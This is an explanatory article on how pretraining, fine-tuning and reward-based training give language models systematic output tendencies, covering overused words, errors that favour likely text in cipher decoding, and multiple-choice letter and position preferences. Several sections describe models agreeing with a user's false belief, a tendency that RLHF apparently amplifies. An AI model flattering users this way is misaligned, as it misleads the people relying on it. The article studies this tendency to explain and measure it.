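# How training produces systematic tendencies in language models' output

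## Training stages, output tendencies and prompt effects

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It produces an answer piece by piece, and it may answer the same question differently a second time. Over thousands of answers, however, patterns appear that nobody asked for. For instance, many models use the word "delve" more often than human writers do, and many will agree with a user who has a fact wrong.

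To explain such a regularity, one has to know its possible sources. The training text may already contain it. The scores that developers gave to the model's answers may have favoured it, perhaps by accident. The network's design and the training algorithm may have led the model to learn one of two habits that worked equally well. The wording of the question may also produce the regularity. Distinguishing these sources requires some knowledge of how developers build a model and how a finished model generates text.

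### Tokens, pretraining and temperature

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A program outside the network then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens.

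The network's output depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Pretraining is the stage that first gives them useful values. The network goes through a very large text collection and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of that probability, so confidently predicting the wrong token produces a large loss. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, repeatedly calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the loss and applies it. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, classes this as supervised learning in the ordinary sense, except that nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next tokens.

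Pretraining produces a base model. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, so pretraining pulls the model towards those frequencies, even trivial ones. If 3% of sentences with a given opening continue with a particular word, a perfectly trained model gives that word a probability of 3%.

Sampling can distort these tendencies without any change to the weights. Most systems have a temperature setting, T, and divide all the scores by it before the softmax. This has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 55% and 45%. The program draws the likelier token 55% of the time at a temperature of 1, 60% at 0.5, 88% at 0.1 and 98% at 0.05. At a temperature of zero it takes the likelier token every time. A hundred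 responses may therefore open with the same word even though the weights give two words nearly equal probabilities, so a report that a model "always" gives some answer means little without the temperature. A fixed opening also narrows what follows, because each token becomes part of the text that the network reads next.

### Post-training

A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Post-training, which covers all the later stages, turns it into a model that answers. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or other models write example responses to a range of prompts, and developers train the model on these examples with the same next-token objective. The model learns the form of a helpful answer, along with any verbal habits the writers had.

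In preference optimisation, raters instead see two responses to one prompt and choose the better. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a single score. The usual assumption is that these choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). If the two responses have scores r and r′, the chance that raters prefer the first is 1/(1 + exp(−(r − r′))). Raters split evenly when the scores are equal. They pick the higher-scoring response 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 88% of the time when it is 2.

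In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then stands in for the raters. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it as the environment in which the language model trains further. In a common version, the language model generates several responses to a prompt, called rollouts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then raises the probability of the rollouts that scored above the group's average and lowers that of the others. The next round starts from the updated weights.

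For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without raters. A program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Shapira and colleagues argue that if such a program favours bad answers, somebody specified it badly, whereas a bias in a reward model statistically reflects the choices of the people whose judgments it was trained on.

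### How far a small reward moves a model

Training on reward alone could carry a model a long way from readable text, so developers usually subtract a penalty. They keep a copy of the model as it was before this stage, the reference model π_ref, and look for the distribution π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price of departure, so a smaller β lets the reward change the model more. (Shapira and colleagues use the same letter for the reciprocal.)

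This problem has an exact solution:

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives r = β log(π∗/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π∗). The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π∗, so π∗ is the only optimum.

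Suppose a word occurs in 1% of the reference model's responses to some prompt, every response with the word gets a reward 0.2 higher than every response without it, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, the odds of the word rise by a factor of e^(0.2/0.1) = e², or about 7.4. They go from 1:99 to 7.4:99, so the word occurs in about 7% of responses. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a reward gap of 0.2 means that raters prefer the response with the word 55% of the time. Few raters would notice such a slight preference in themselves, but it makes the word about seven times as common. With β at 0.05 the rate would be about 36%, and at 0.02 it would exceed 99%.

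The arithmetic is the same as for temperature, with β replacing T and a reward gap replacing the gap between token scores. Both calculations divide the gap before exponentiating it, which turns small differences into large ratios. However, temperature is applied at each draw without changing the model's weights, while training on the reward changes them.

In practice, nobody rewards a word directly, and responses that contain it differ from the rest in many other ways. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result that covers this case. In the notation used here, the change in any feature's rate equals the feature's covariance with exp(r/β) across the reference model's responses, divided by Z. So if a word appears more often in well-organised answers, and raters like well-organised answers, the word becomes more common even if no rater cares about it. The change also scales with p(1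 − p), where p is the feature's rate in the reference model, so a feature that the reference model never produces stays at zero. When β is small, a few responses with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest, and comparing average rewards may then wrongly predict whether the feature becomes more or less common.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose a model can solve an equation in two correct ways and uses one ten times as often as the other. A reward for correct answers leaves that ten-to-one ratio in place. Habits that don't affect the reward therefore persist, and their explanation lies in an earlier stage of training.

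*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to work in control theory from the 2000s, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it independently. The same form underlies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Rearranging the solution expresses the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. Z cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so developers can train the language model directly on the raters' choices.

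The formula is best read as giving a direction and an order of magnitude, because it assumes that the distribution for each prompt can be chosen freely, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all prompts. Shapira and colleagues claim only that standard algorithms are meant to approximate the optimum near the end of training, given a sufficiently flexible network. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when the network cannot represent the optimum, a small β drives training towards a few valid outputs instead. The penalty may not prevent this narrowing because, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward objective creates the pressure towards few outcomes and the penalty only opposes it.

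### The comparison with operant conditioning

In operant conditioning, an animal's actions become more frequent when they have good consequences. *Why Private Events Are Associative* (Epstein, 2009) recounts the psychologist B. F. Skinner's view that an animal "emits" such behaviour with a certain probability when a stimulus is present, and that the stimulus does not directly trigger it. Sampling from a language model π(y|x) fits this description rather well, because the model emits a response y with some probability given the prompt x. Training then raises or lowers that probability depending on the response's score.

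The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* traces early learning machines back to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, the principle that animals repeat behavior that brought them good outcomes. Marvin Minsky built one such machine in 1951, in close consultation with Skinner, using 40 artificial synapses to simulate rats in a maze.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) shows that a reward affects a language model differently when it depends on the model's behaviour. Pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, played a text game in which they answered A or B on each of two turns. Supervised training had already taught them to answer B and then A. One copy in each pair now received a reward with probability 0.9 after that sequence and 0.1 after any other. The other copy received the same rewards, episode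 by episode, whatever it answered. Both received a small penalty for opening with B. Over eight pairs, the copies whose rewards depended on their answers gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 episodes. The other copies gave it in 634 and drifted towards answering A twice, which avoided the penalty. This is a toy game, and Schulz trained only part of the last four of the network's 28 layers.

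The comparison with dog training fails because a dog that sits on command eats a biscuit, while a language model in ordinary reinforcement learning receives nothing. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* stresses that a separate program computes a score, and gradient descent changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The essay instead compares training to breeding from the dogs that sit. This comparison is also imperfect, since a breeder waits for chance variation and gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight, but it doesn't imply that the model receives a reward. A model can come to overuse a word without wanting anything or ever seeing its score.

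*Reward is not the optimization target* goes further, arguing that reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce systems that pursue reward as a goal. The essay limits this claim to one family of algorithms, which includes those most used for RLHF. A commenter on the essay agreed only in part. Whether a trained model seeks reward is partly an empirical question, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, have proposed a way to measure it. The explanation of a model's word frequencies or answer positions does not depend on whether it seeks reward.

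A rat must press a lever before food can reinforce the pressing, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning with a large repertoire from pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning has no operant counterpart, since the model trains on the right response itself rather than on the consequences of its own response. Animals can also learn much faster. One bout of food poisoning may be enough to make an animal avoid a taste, while the encyclopedia entry cites a system that needed the equivalent of 38 days of play for each Atari game (later systems have needed under two hours on many games).

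Taste aversion in rats illustrates a problem that often arises when language models are trained with rewards. A rat that feels sick after drinking flavoured water in the presence of lights and noises will avoid the flavour but not the lights and noises. If it receives shocks instead, it comes to fear the lights and noises but not the flavour. The rat experienced all of them together, and its make-up determined which ones it linked to the sickness or the shock. A language model's reward often doesn't identify which part of a response earned it, because one score covers several hundred tokens. The update raises the probability of the whole response, including both its correct reasoning and its stock phrases.

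### Dispositions, artifacts and prompt effects

An output tendency is a feature of a model's responses that occurs at a measurably different rate than in a stated comparison, which may be human text, another model or an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). A claim about a tendency has to include the comparison. For example, if a model uses a word more often than newspapers do but exactly as often as its reference model does, the last stage of training did not cause the difference from newspapers.

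An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit its training data equally well. The rat's readiness to blame the taste is a biological example. In neural networks, part of the bias comes from the architecture. Rothschild gives the example of convolutional image networks, whose design makes them process every small patch of a picture in the same way. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing program that was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right, and it still did so after the experimenters moved the coin. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards in training, so the reward cannot explain why the program learned one rather than the other.

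Running to the right is also a training artifact, meaning a learned disposition that the developers did not intend and that comes from an incidental feature of the data, the reward or the algorithm. Here, that feature was the coin's fixed position. In another of their examples, a program for detecting pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture, an incidental feature of the data.

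The clearest way to distinguish a learned disposition from a prompt effect is to change either the weights or the prompts while holding the other fixed, then compare the outputs. If a feature's rate changes when only the weights change, the weights account for the change, and if the tendency persists over a stated range of prompts, it is a learned disposition. Any difference that results from changing only the prompts is a prompt effect. Both comparisons require the temperature, other sampling settings and any filtering of answers to stay the same. For example, a system that starts generating ten candidates and returning the one with the highest reward will shift its output with no change to the weights or prompt.

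Schulz's experiment isolated the effect of changing the weights. After the game, each copy started a new task with its prompt cleared and its optimiser (the part of the training program that keeps a running record of past updates) reset, so only the weights could carry the earlier training forward. In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers learned the new task faster than its twin.

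The opposite intervention changes the prompt and keeps the weights fixed. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a direct request to name a US state repeatedly produced California and Texas. When they asked for a set of answers with a probability for each, the distribution came close to the frequency of the states' names in a large collection of pretraining text. Because the weights were the same throughout, the difference is a prompt effect. The narrow range of answers to the direct request may still be a learned disposition, which would be tested by comparing different weights on the same prompt.

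Agreement with a user's mistaken belief depends on both the prompt and training. Shapira and colleagues define it only for prompts that signal a false belief, as the average degree to which responses endorse that belief. Without such a belief in the prompt, there is nothing to agree with, but training can change how much the model agrees when there is one. The following table uses invented figures for the share of responses that endorse one particular false claim.

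| Model | Prompt without the user's belief | Prompt with the user's belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| After post-training | 5% | 40% | 35 points |

Training raises the rate of agreement from 15% to 40% on prompts with the belief (the column for those prompts), and adding the belief to the prompt raises the trained model's rate from 5% to 40% (the bottom row). Both changes matter because training increased the prompt's effect from 5 points to 35. This kind of agreement is a learned disposition that applies to prompts in which a user holds a mistaken belief. Skinner called the equivalent in animals discriminative control. A pigeon that receives grain for pecking only while a light is on learns to peck when the light is on and seldom pecks otherwise.

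Comparing a base model with the finished model can show that post-training produced a disposition, but not whether the example responses or the reward was responsible, because the comparison covers every later training stage at once. Separating their effects requires checkpoints saved between stages, which outsiders seldom have. Users of a commercial system cannot change the weights and may not see the whole prompt, since the company can add its own instructions. If a tendency persists through every rewording they try, that is evidence of a disposition, but a hidden instruction could produce the same result.

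## Errors that lean towards likely text

Pretraining makes a model favour wording that is common in its training text. This helps the model continue text, but it can lead to errors when a task has a single right answer and that answer is an unusual string of words. For example, the models that researchers have tested are much better at decoding a message when the decoded sentence is ordinary, although this should make no difference to the task. Their wrong answers tend to be more ordinary than the correct ones.

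### From the objective to the errors

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted these errors from the training objective and then tested for them. (Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it.) Their method comes from biology and cognitive science, where researchers often explain an animal's abilities by the problems it has to solve. For example, Clark's nutcracker, which stores thousands of seeds each year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which relies much less on stored seeds. A language model's problem is to predict the next word of internet text, so its output should show traces of that problem even when people use the model for something else.

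The argument rests on Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the input, and the second is the probability of the output as text, regardless of the input. In a deterministic task only one output fits, so the first factor is zero for all the others and the second should not matter. But a trained network has learned the fit only approximately, and the softmax never gives any candidate a probability of exactly zero. Several candidates therefore remain possible, and the more common text has an advantage.

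Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is decoding a sentence that ends "a bridge of their owl", and that "own" is 10,000 times as probable as "owl" at that point in ordinary text. If the model's reading of the coded letters favours "owl" by 100 to 1, the product of these two factors still favours "own" by 100 to 1. If the reading favoured "owl" by a million to one, "owl" would win by 100 to 1, even though the preference for "own" in ordinary text had not changed. McCoy and colleagues expect a network to behave much like a system that computes the two factors, but they do not claim that it actually does so.

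They also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, because training includes fewer examples of the rare tasks. Improbable inputs should also hurt performance, but less than improbable outputs, because the model is given the input but has to generate the output. All these claims are about relative difficulty, so a model may still solve the harder cases.

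The training objective makes the network learn the frequencies in its training data, but these override the right answer only when the network has learned the task itself imperfectly. A perfect predictor of internet text would decode a cipher correctly wherever the text contained one, so the objective alone does not produce the errors.

### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl", and moving each letter back 13 places decodes it. With a shift of 2, "stay" becomes "uvca", and the decoding method is the same except that each letter moves back 2 places.

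The cipher lets an experimenter vary the probability of the answer while keeping the task the same. With a shift of 13, "fgnl" decodes to "stay" and "fgnm" to "staz". Both take the same steps to decode, but "stay" is more probable because it is a word and "staz" is not.

It also separates how common a task is from how hard it is. McCoy and colleagues counted shift ciphers in C4, a large public collection of web text. The most frequent shifts were 13 (used in online forums to hide spoilers and puzzle hints), 3 (used by Julius Caesar) and 1 (the simplest illustration). A shift of 13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of 2. If decoding is hard because it requires counting through the alphabet, a shift of 2 should be easier than 3 and much easier than 13.

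GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern. When the answers were ordinary English sentences, it decoded 82% correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13, the three common shifts. It decoded less than 3% with any other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other. Frequency does not fully explain these results, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, which may have a different mix of documents from C4.

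Results on sorting tasks are consistent with this explanation. C4 contains about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but 32% in reverse. For numbers, ascending and descending order appear about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending, so reversing a familiar procedure is not enough by itself to cause the drop in accuracy.

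### Probable and improbable answers

To vary how probable the correct answer was, McCoy and colleagues started with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They used another language model to replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then made a third, highly improbable set by shuffling all but the first and last words of these altered sentences. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones.

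The same thing happened on tasks without a cipher. GPT-4 restored a reversed list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a high-probability sentence and 53% when it was a low-probability one. For messages in Pig Latin, a children's word game that rearranges the letters of each word, its accuracy fell from 83% to 28%. The effect was much smaller for acronyms, where GPT-4 scored 76% when the initials spelled a common word and 67% when they spelled a rare one.

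The content of a model's errors is better evidence of a lean towards likely text than a drop in accuracy, which could simply mean that strange sentences are harder in some general way. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence to an implausible word at most two letter-edits away, then encoded the result. When decoding these sentences, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both returned the likelier original more often than the right answer. GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own", "otters" to "others", and "beige responsibility" to "big responsibility". The paper calls these answers "regularized". General difficulty would produce errors of many kinds, whereas these errors restore the sentence that a reader would have expected.

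With rarer shifts, where GPT-4 could extract little from the coded letters, it often produced well-known text. It decoded one sentence about a professor of humanities, encoded with a shift of 10, as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. This fits the Bayesian account, in which the probability of the output counts for more as the evidence from the input gets weaker. The prompt also affects which text is likely. When decoding a shift of 2, GPT-4 turned "decision" into "decryption", which is a rarer word in general but a natural one after instructions about a cipher.

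With a shift of 13, encoding and decoding are the same operation on the letters, because two shifts of 13 go all the way around the alphabet. GPT-4 nevertheless got 51% right when decoding into ordinary English and 21% when encoding from it. As expected from the argument, it did better when the improbable string was the input than when it had to produce that string.

These results do not show directly that pretraining caused the errors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both been through post-training, and the experiments did not compare them with their base models, so post-training may have sharpened the preference for likely text. McCoy and colleagues left later training out of their analysis, arguing that next-word prediction takes up far more of the process. The case for pretraining is that they could predict the direction of the errors on a range of tasks from its objective, without appealing to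 a reward.

### What happens when the model writes out its steps

Chain-of-thought prompting tells a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This might remove the problem, since shifting a single letter leaves little room for guessing at sentences. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested this in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, using GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The models decoded single words letter by letter, at all 25 shifts. Every word had seven letters and two tokens, so length and tokenisation could not explain differences in the results. The correct answers ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

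GPT-4's average accuracy rose from close to zero at most shifts to 32% overall, and three factors appeared to influence the results. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. This pattern would be expected if each step through the alphabet carried a risk of error and the model could step in either direction, since decoding a shift of 25 takes only one step forward. Accuracy jumped at 13 even though that shift requires the most steps, which suggests that the model had memorised a familiar cipher. At the same shift, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words but only 26% of the least probable. A regression that included all three factors found a significant effect of each.

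Prabhakar and colleagues also used the written steps to see where the errors arose. They checked whether the letters GPT-4 had written down were right, and then whether its final word was right. Each row of the table covers 100 words.

| Shift and type of answer | Letters right, word right | Letters right, word wrong | Letters wrong, word right | Letters wrong, word wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, common word | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
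| 4, nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13, common word | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

When the shift was 4 and the correct answer was a nonsense word, GPT-4 wrote down the right letters 21 times, but in 14 of those cases it then gave the wrong word, even though it only had to join the letters. The same habit helped with common words. GPT-4 got all the letters right only 26 times but the word right 53 times, because it often corrected a faulty sequence to the right word. These corrections were even more common with a shift of 13, perhaps because the model could also go straight from a familiar coded word to its meaning.

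GPT-4 could do the necessary arithmetic, since it was almost always right when Prabhakar and colleagues gave it an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters. Writing out the letters also improved its accuracy. When the researchers prompted it to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy dropped back to about what it had been without any steps.

### OpenAI's o1 and later models

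OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, which made it a stronger test. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested the September 2024 preview version on some of the earlier tasks. It was far more accurate than its predecessors, and on the original versions of the tasks it did about as well with the rare variant as with the common one. But it still did better when the correct answer was more probable. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

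o1's gap of 45 points is no smaller than GPT-4's gap of 38. A probable answer multiplied GPT-4's odds of being right by about 7 and o1's by about 13. This comparison is rough, since getting a few more sentences right or wrong would change o1's figure considerably, but it gives no sign that training for reasoning weakened the effect on this task. o1 was more accurate overall, and did almost as well on the least probable answers as GPT-4 did on the most probable ones.

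The equal scores on rare and common tasks could also have hidden a difference, because o1 got nearly everything right on both. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the coded sentences were less probable, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12.

There is little evidence on later models. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model without o1's training for reasoning, at the end of 2024. At shifts of 3, 6 and 9, it decoded 100%, 80% and 68% of texts made of English words, but only 28%, 40% and 32% of texts made of nonsense words. There were 25 texts of each kind. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of some English words. That is plausible for a shift of 3, but text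 coded with a shift of 6 or 9 is rare on the web, and the gaps at those shifts were still 40 and 36 points. A preference for likely answers explains those gaps more easily. *CipherBank* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, deciphered text better than ordinary chat models, but it reported scores by type of cipher, which cannot show whether the probability of the answer mattered.

A search found no test of a leading model from 2025 or 2026 that varies the probability of the answer. The size of the effect in current systems is therefore unknown, and the figures for GPT-4 and o1 are not a reliable estimate of it. Current models may well decode these short sentences almost perfectly, in which case the old test would no longer show a difference even if one remained.

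### Do people make the same errors?

People also do better on familiar material. They read predictable sentences more easily, and they often perform a practised task better than a new one of the same kind. They can even mistake an unlikely sentence for a more likely one. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. The researchers think people would probably also turn "owl" into "own" when decoding.

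This is a good objection to treating regularised errors as peculiar to language models. Anyone unsure of the evidence is sensible to rely on what is usually true, and the Bayesian argument applies to people as much as to networks. The model's errors still need explaining, though, and the frequencies it has learned are part of the explanation.

The objection is less convincing for the differences between shifts. Someone who can move letters back by one place and by three can presumably move them back by two, but GPT-4 scored 82% and 76% on the first two tasks and 2% on the third. It also seems unlikely that many people would write down seven correct letters and then misread them two times out of three. But none of these studies tested people on the same problems under the same conditions, and McCoy and colleagues accept that a firm claim about the difference between people and models would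 require such a test.

### Can the effect disappear while the preference stays?

The "owl" example shows how this could happen. Reading the letters more accurately changed the answer, even though the preference for "own" stayed at 10,000 to 1. A reasoning model that checks each letter several times, or a system that writes a short program to do the decoding, could reach full accuracy in the same way. Equal accuracy would then show that the tendency had gone from the output in that setting, but not that training had altered the underlying disposition, which might return on a problem too long or too obscure for the model to check.

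The number of tokens that o1 used provides some evidence for this. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning but reported its length. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% when it had to join the first letters of the words and 99.9% when it had to join the second letters. The second task is much rarer, and o1 used far more tokens on it. On all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, o1 also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. These cases required more work from o1 even where its accuracy was the same. However, the extra length does not prove that the model kept leaning towards a likelier answer and correcting itself, and the length was almost the same for the common and rare tasks in three of the five pairs.

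A more direct approach is to remove the evidence and measure the model's bias. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. A random string supports no shift over any other, so an unbiased model would give all 26 options, from 0 to 25, equal probability. Cheng and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave each option and estimated a single underlying distribution from many strings. Because the strings contain no evidence, the estimate is close to a simple average of the model's log-odds.

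None of the three small models that Cheng and colleagues tested, two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and one of Meta's Llama 3.2, spread its probability evenly across the possible shifts. The larger Gemma model put much of its probability on a single shift, which they tentatively connect with Caesar's use of 3. This shows that a model can have a preference even when no answer is more correct than another, but the result concerns the choice of a shift, and nobody has yet reported the same measurement for decoded sentences in a large reasoning model. The preference may not be specific to ciphers, since a model that favours certain numbers whatever the question would give a similar result.

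## Preferences for answer letters and positions in multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question gives a model a list of options, usually labelled A to D, and asks for the letter of the right one. The order of the options affects many models' answers, though it should make no difference. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of this effect, covering 20 models and three sets of questions. One set was MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Meta's LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on the original questions. When the researchers moved every correct answer to A, it scored 68.2%, and when they moved every correct answer to D, it scored 41.2%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 60.9% with the correct answers at D to 74.2% with them at C. With every correct answer at A, LLaMA-30B outscored GPT-3.5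 Turbo, which was 14 points ahead on the original questions.

### Telling a letter from a place

The letter A normally labels the first option, so a model that answers "A" too often may favour either the letter or the position. If it favours the letter, its weights give the output token "A" a high probability whatever the question is. A preference for the position depends instead on where the option's text appears in the prompt.

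Reordering the options while leaving the letters in place cannot distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, but changing the labels can. The table below shows how three imaginary models might answer "Which of these metals rusts?"

| Options as presented | Knows the answer | Always picks the letter A | Always picks the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: A copper, B iron, C zinc, D tin | iron | copper | copper |
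| Reordered: A tin, B copper, C iron, D zinc | iron | tin | tin |
| Relabelled: B copper, D iron, A zinc, C tin | iron | zinc | copper |
| Without labels: copper, iron, zinc, tin | iron | no letter to pick | copper |

When the options are reordered, the model that favours a letter and the model that favours the first place both switch from copper to tin. This shows that their choices don't depend on the content, but not whether they depend on the letter or the position. When the options are kept in their original order and relabelled, the first model follows its letter to zinc, while the second stays with copper.

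Real models are seldom this mechanical. More often, the preference decides a choice that was already close. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) describes how Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered a question about the type of energy a radiator gives off. It chose A in all four orders tested, so it was right only when "heat" was at A. In the other three, "heat" still received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability. The model had considerable evidence for the right answer, but not enough to outweigh its preference. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so A was always first, and the preference could be for the letter or for the position.

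They used the same procedure, a permutation test, on whole sets of questions. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once at each letter. They then measured what they call the flip rate, the share of questions on which the chosen content changed. Phi-3-mini's answer to the radiator question counts as a flip because the content changed, even though the letter stayed the same.

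### Evidence that the letter matters

Zheng and colleagues tried shuffling the answer labels and removing them. They measured the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the four possible letters of the correct answer, which is zero if the letter makes no difference. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with the usual labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 with no labels. On a set of science questions, the figures were 3.3, 3.7 and 0.6. Shuffling lets each letter appear in every position, so position could not explain the imbalance that remained. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the preference for letter tokens was a main cause of the imbalance.

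The result without labels is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 Turbo also had to change the form of its answer, writing out its chosen option instead of a letter. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options' full text, adjusted for length. Some of these models, including LLaMA-30B, still clearly preferred certain positions. In two Llama 2 models, the imbalance on MMLU grew slightly without labels, which could mean that their preferences for letters and positions had partly cancelled each other.

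Removing the labels had a different effect when models wrote the questions themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all the models underused D. Without labels, the correct answers shifted towards the first position. A likely reason is that the correct answer is the most natural text to write straight after a question, and that labels partly offset this tendency to put it first.

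Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the letters preferred by models of different sizes that had been trained on the same data. They suspect that the preferences result from a combination of the data, its order, the size of the model and the training settings. A model may prefer a letter partly because it was the right answer more often in the training text, but that frequency does not determine the preference by itself.

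LLaMA-30B is a base model, so the preference can arise without post-training. Post-training can also change it. Falcon-40B, another base model, scored highest on MMLU when the correct answers were at C (64.8%). The version trained to follow instructions scored highest when they were at D (69.1%) and lowest when they were at A (38.3%).

Each model's preference was fairly similar across subjects, which indicates that these preferences are learned. LLaMA-30B favoured A and B, and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured B and C. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them fairly did not reduce its bias (the measure of bias rose from 5.5 to 6.1). The prompt can still change the preference. LLaMA-30B avoided C when it saw only the question, but favoured C after five worked examples.

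### Measuring the preference and dividing it out

Two years earlier, in *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had measured such a preference with a simple test, in which the model labels an input with no content. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 two film reviews labelled "Negative" and "Positive", followed by "N/A" in place of a third review to label. GPT-3 should have given each label a probability of 50%, but it gave "Positive" 61.8%.

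To correct for this, they divided each label's probability by its probability on the content-free input and chose the label with the larger result. In this example, "Positive" now needs a probability above 61.8% from GPT-3, rather than 50%, to be chosen. They averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs, including an empty string. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, depending on the task.

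Zhao and colleagues traced the uneven probabilities to three causes. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the examples in the prompt, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its pretraining text. When the prompt had three positive examples followed by one negative, nearly 90% of GPT-3's answers were negative. In a task with 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The first two causes depend on the prompt, so the content-free answer reflects both the weights and that particular prompt, and has to be measured again whenever the examples change.

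Later work applied the idea to multiple-choice questions. *SCOPE* (2025) estimates a model's preference for certain answer positions from many prompts without content, and *ABCD* (2026) uses questions made of random words. However, a model may respond differently to an empty question than to a real one. Ok and colleagues note that content-free estimates sometimes make results worse.

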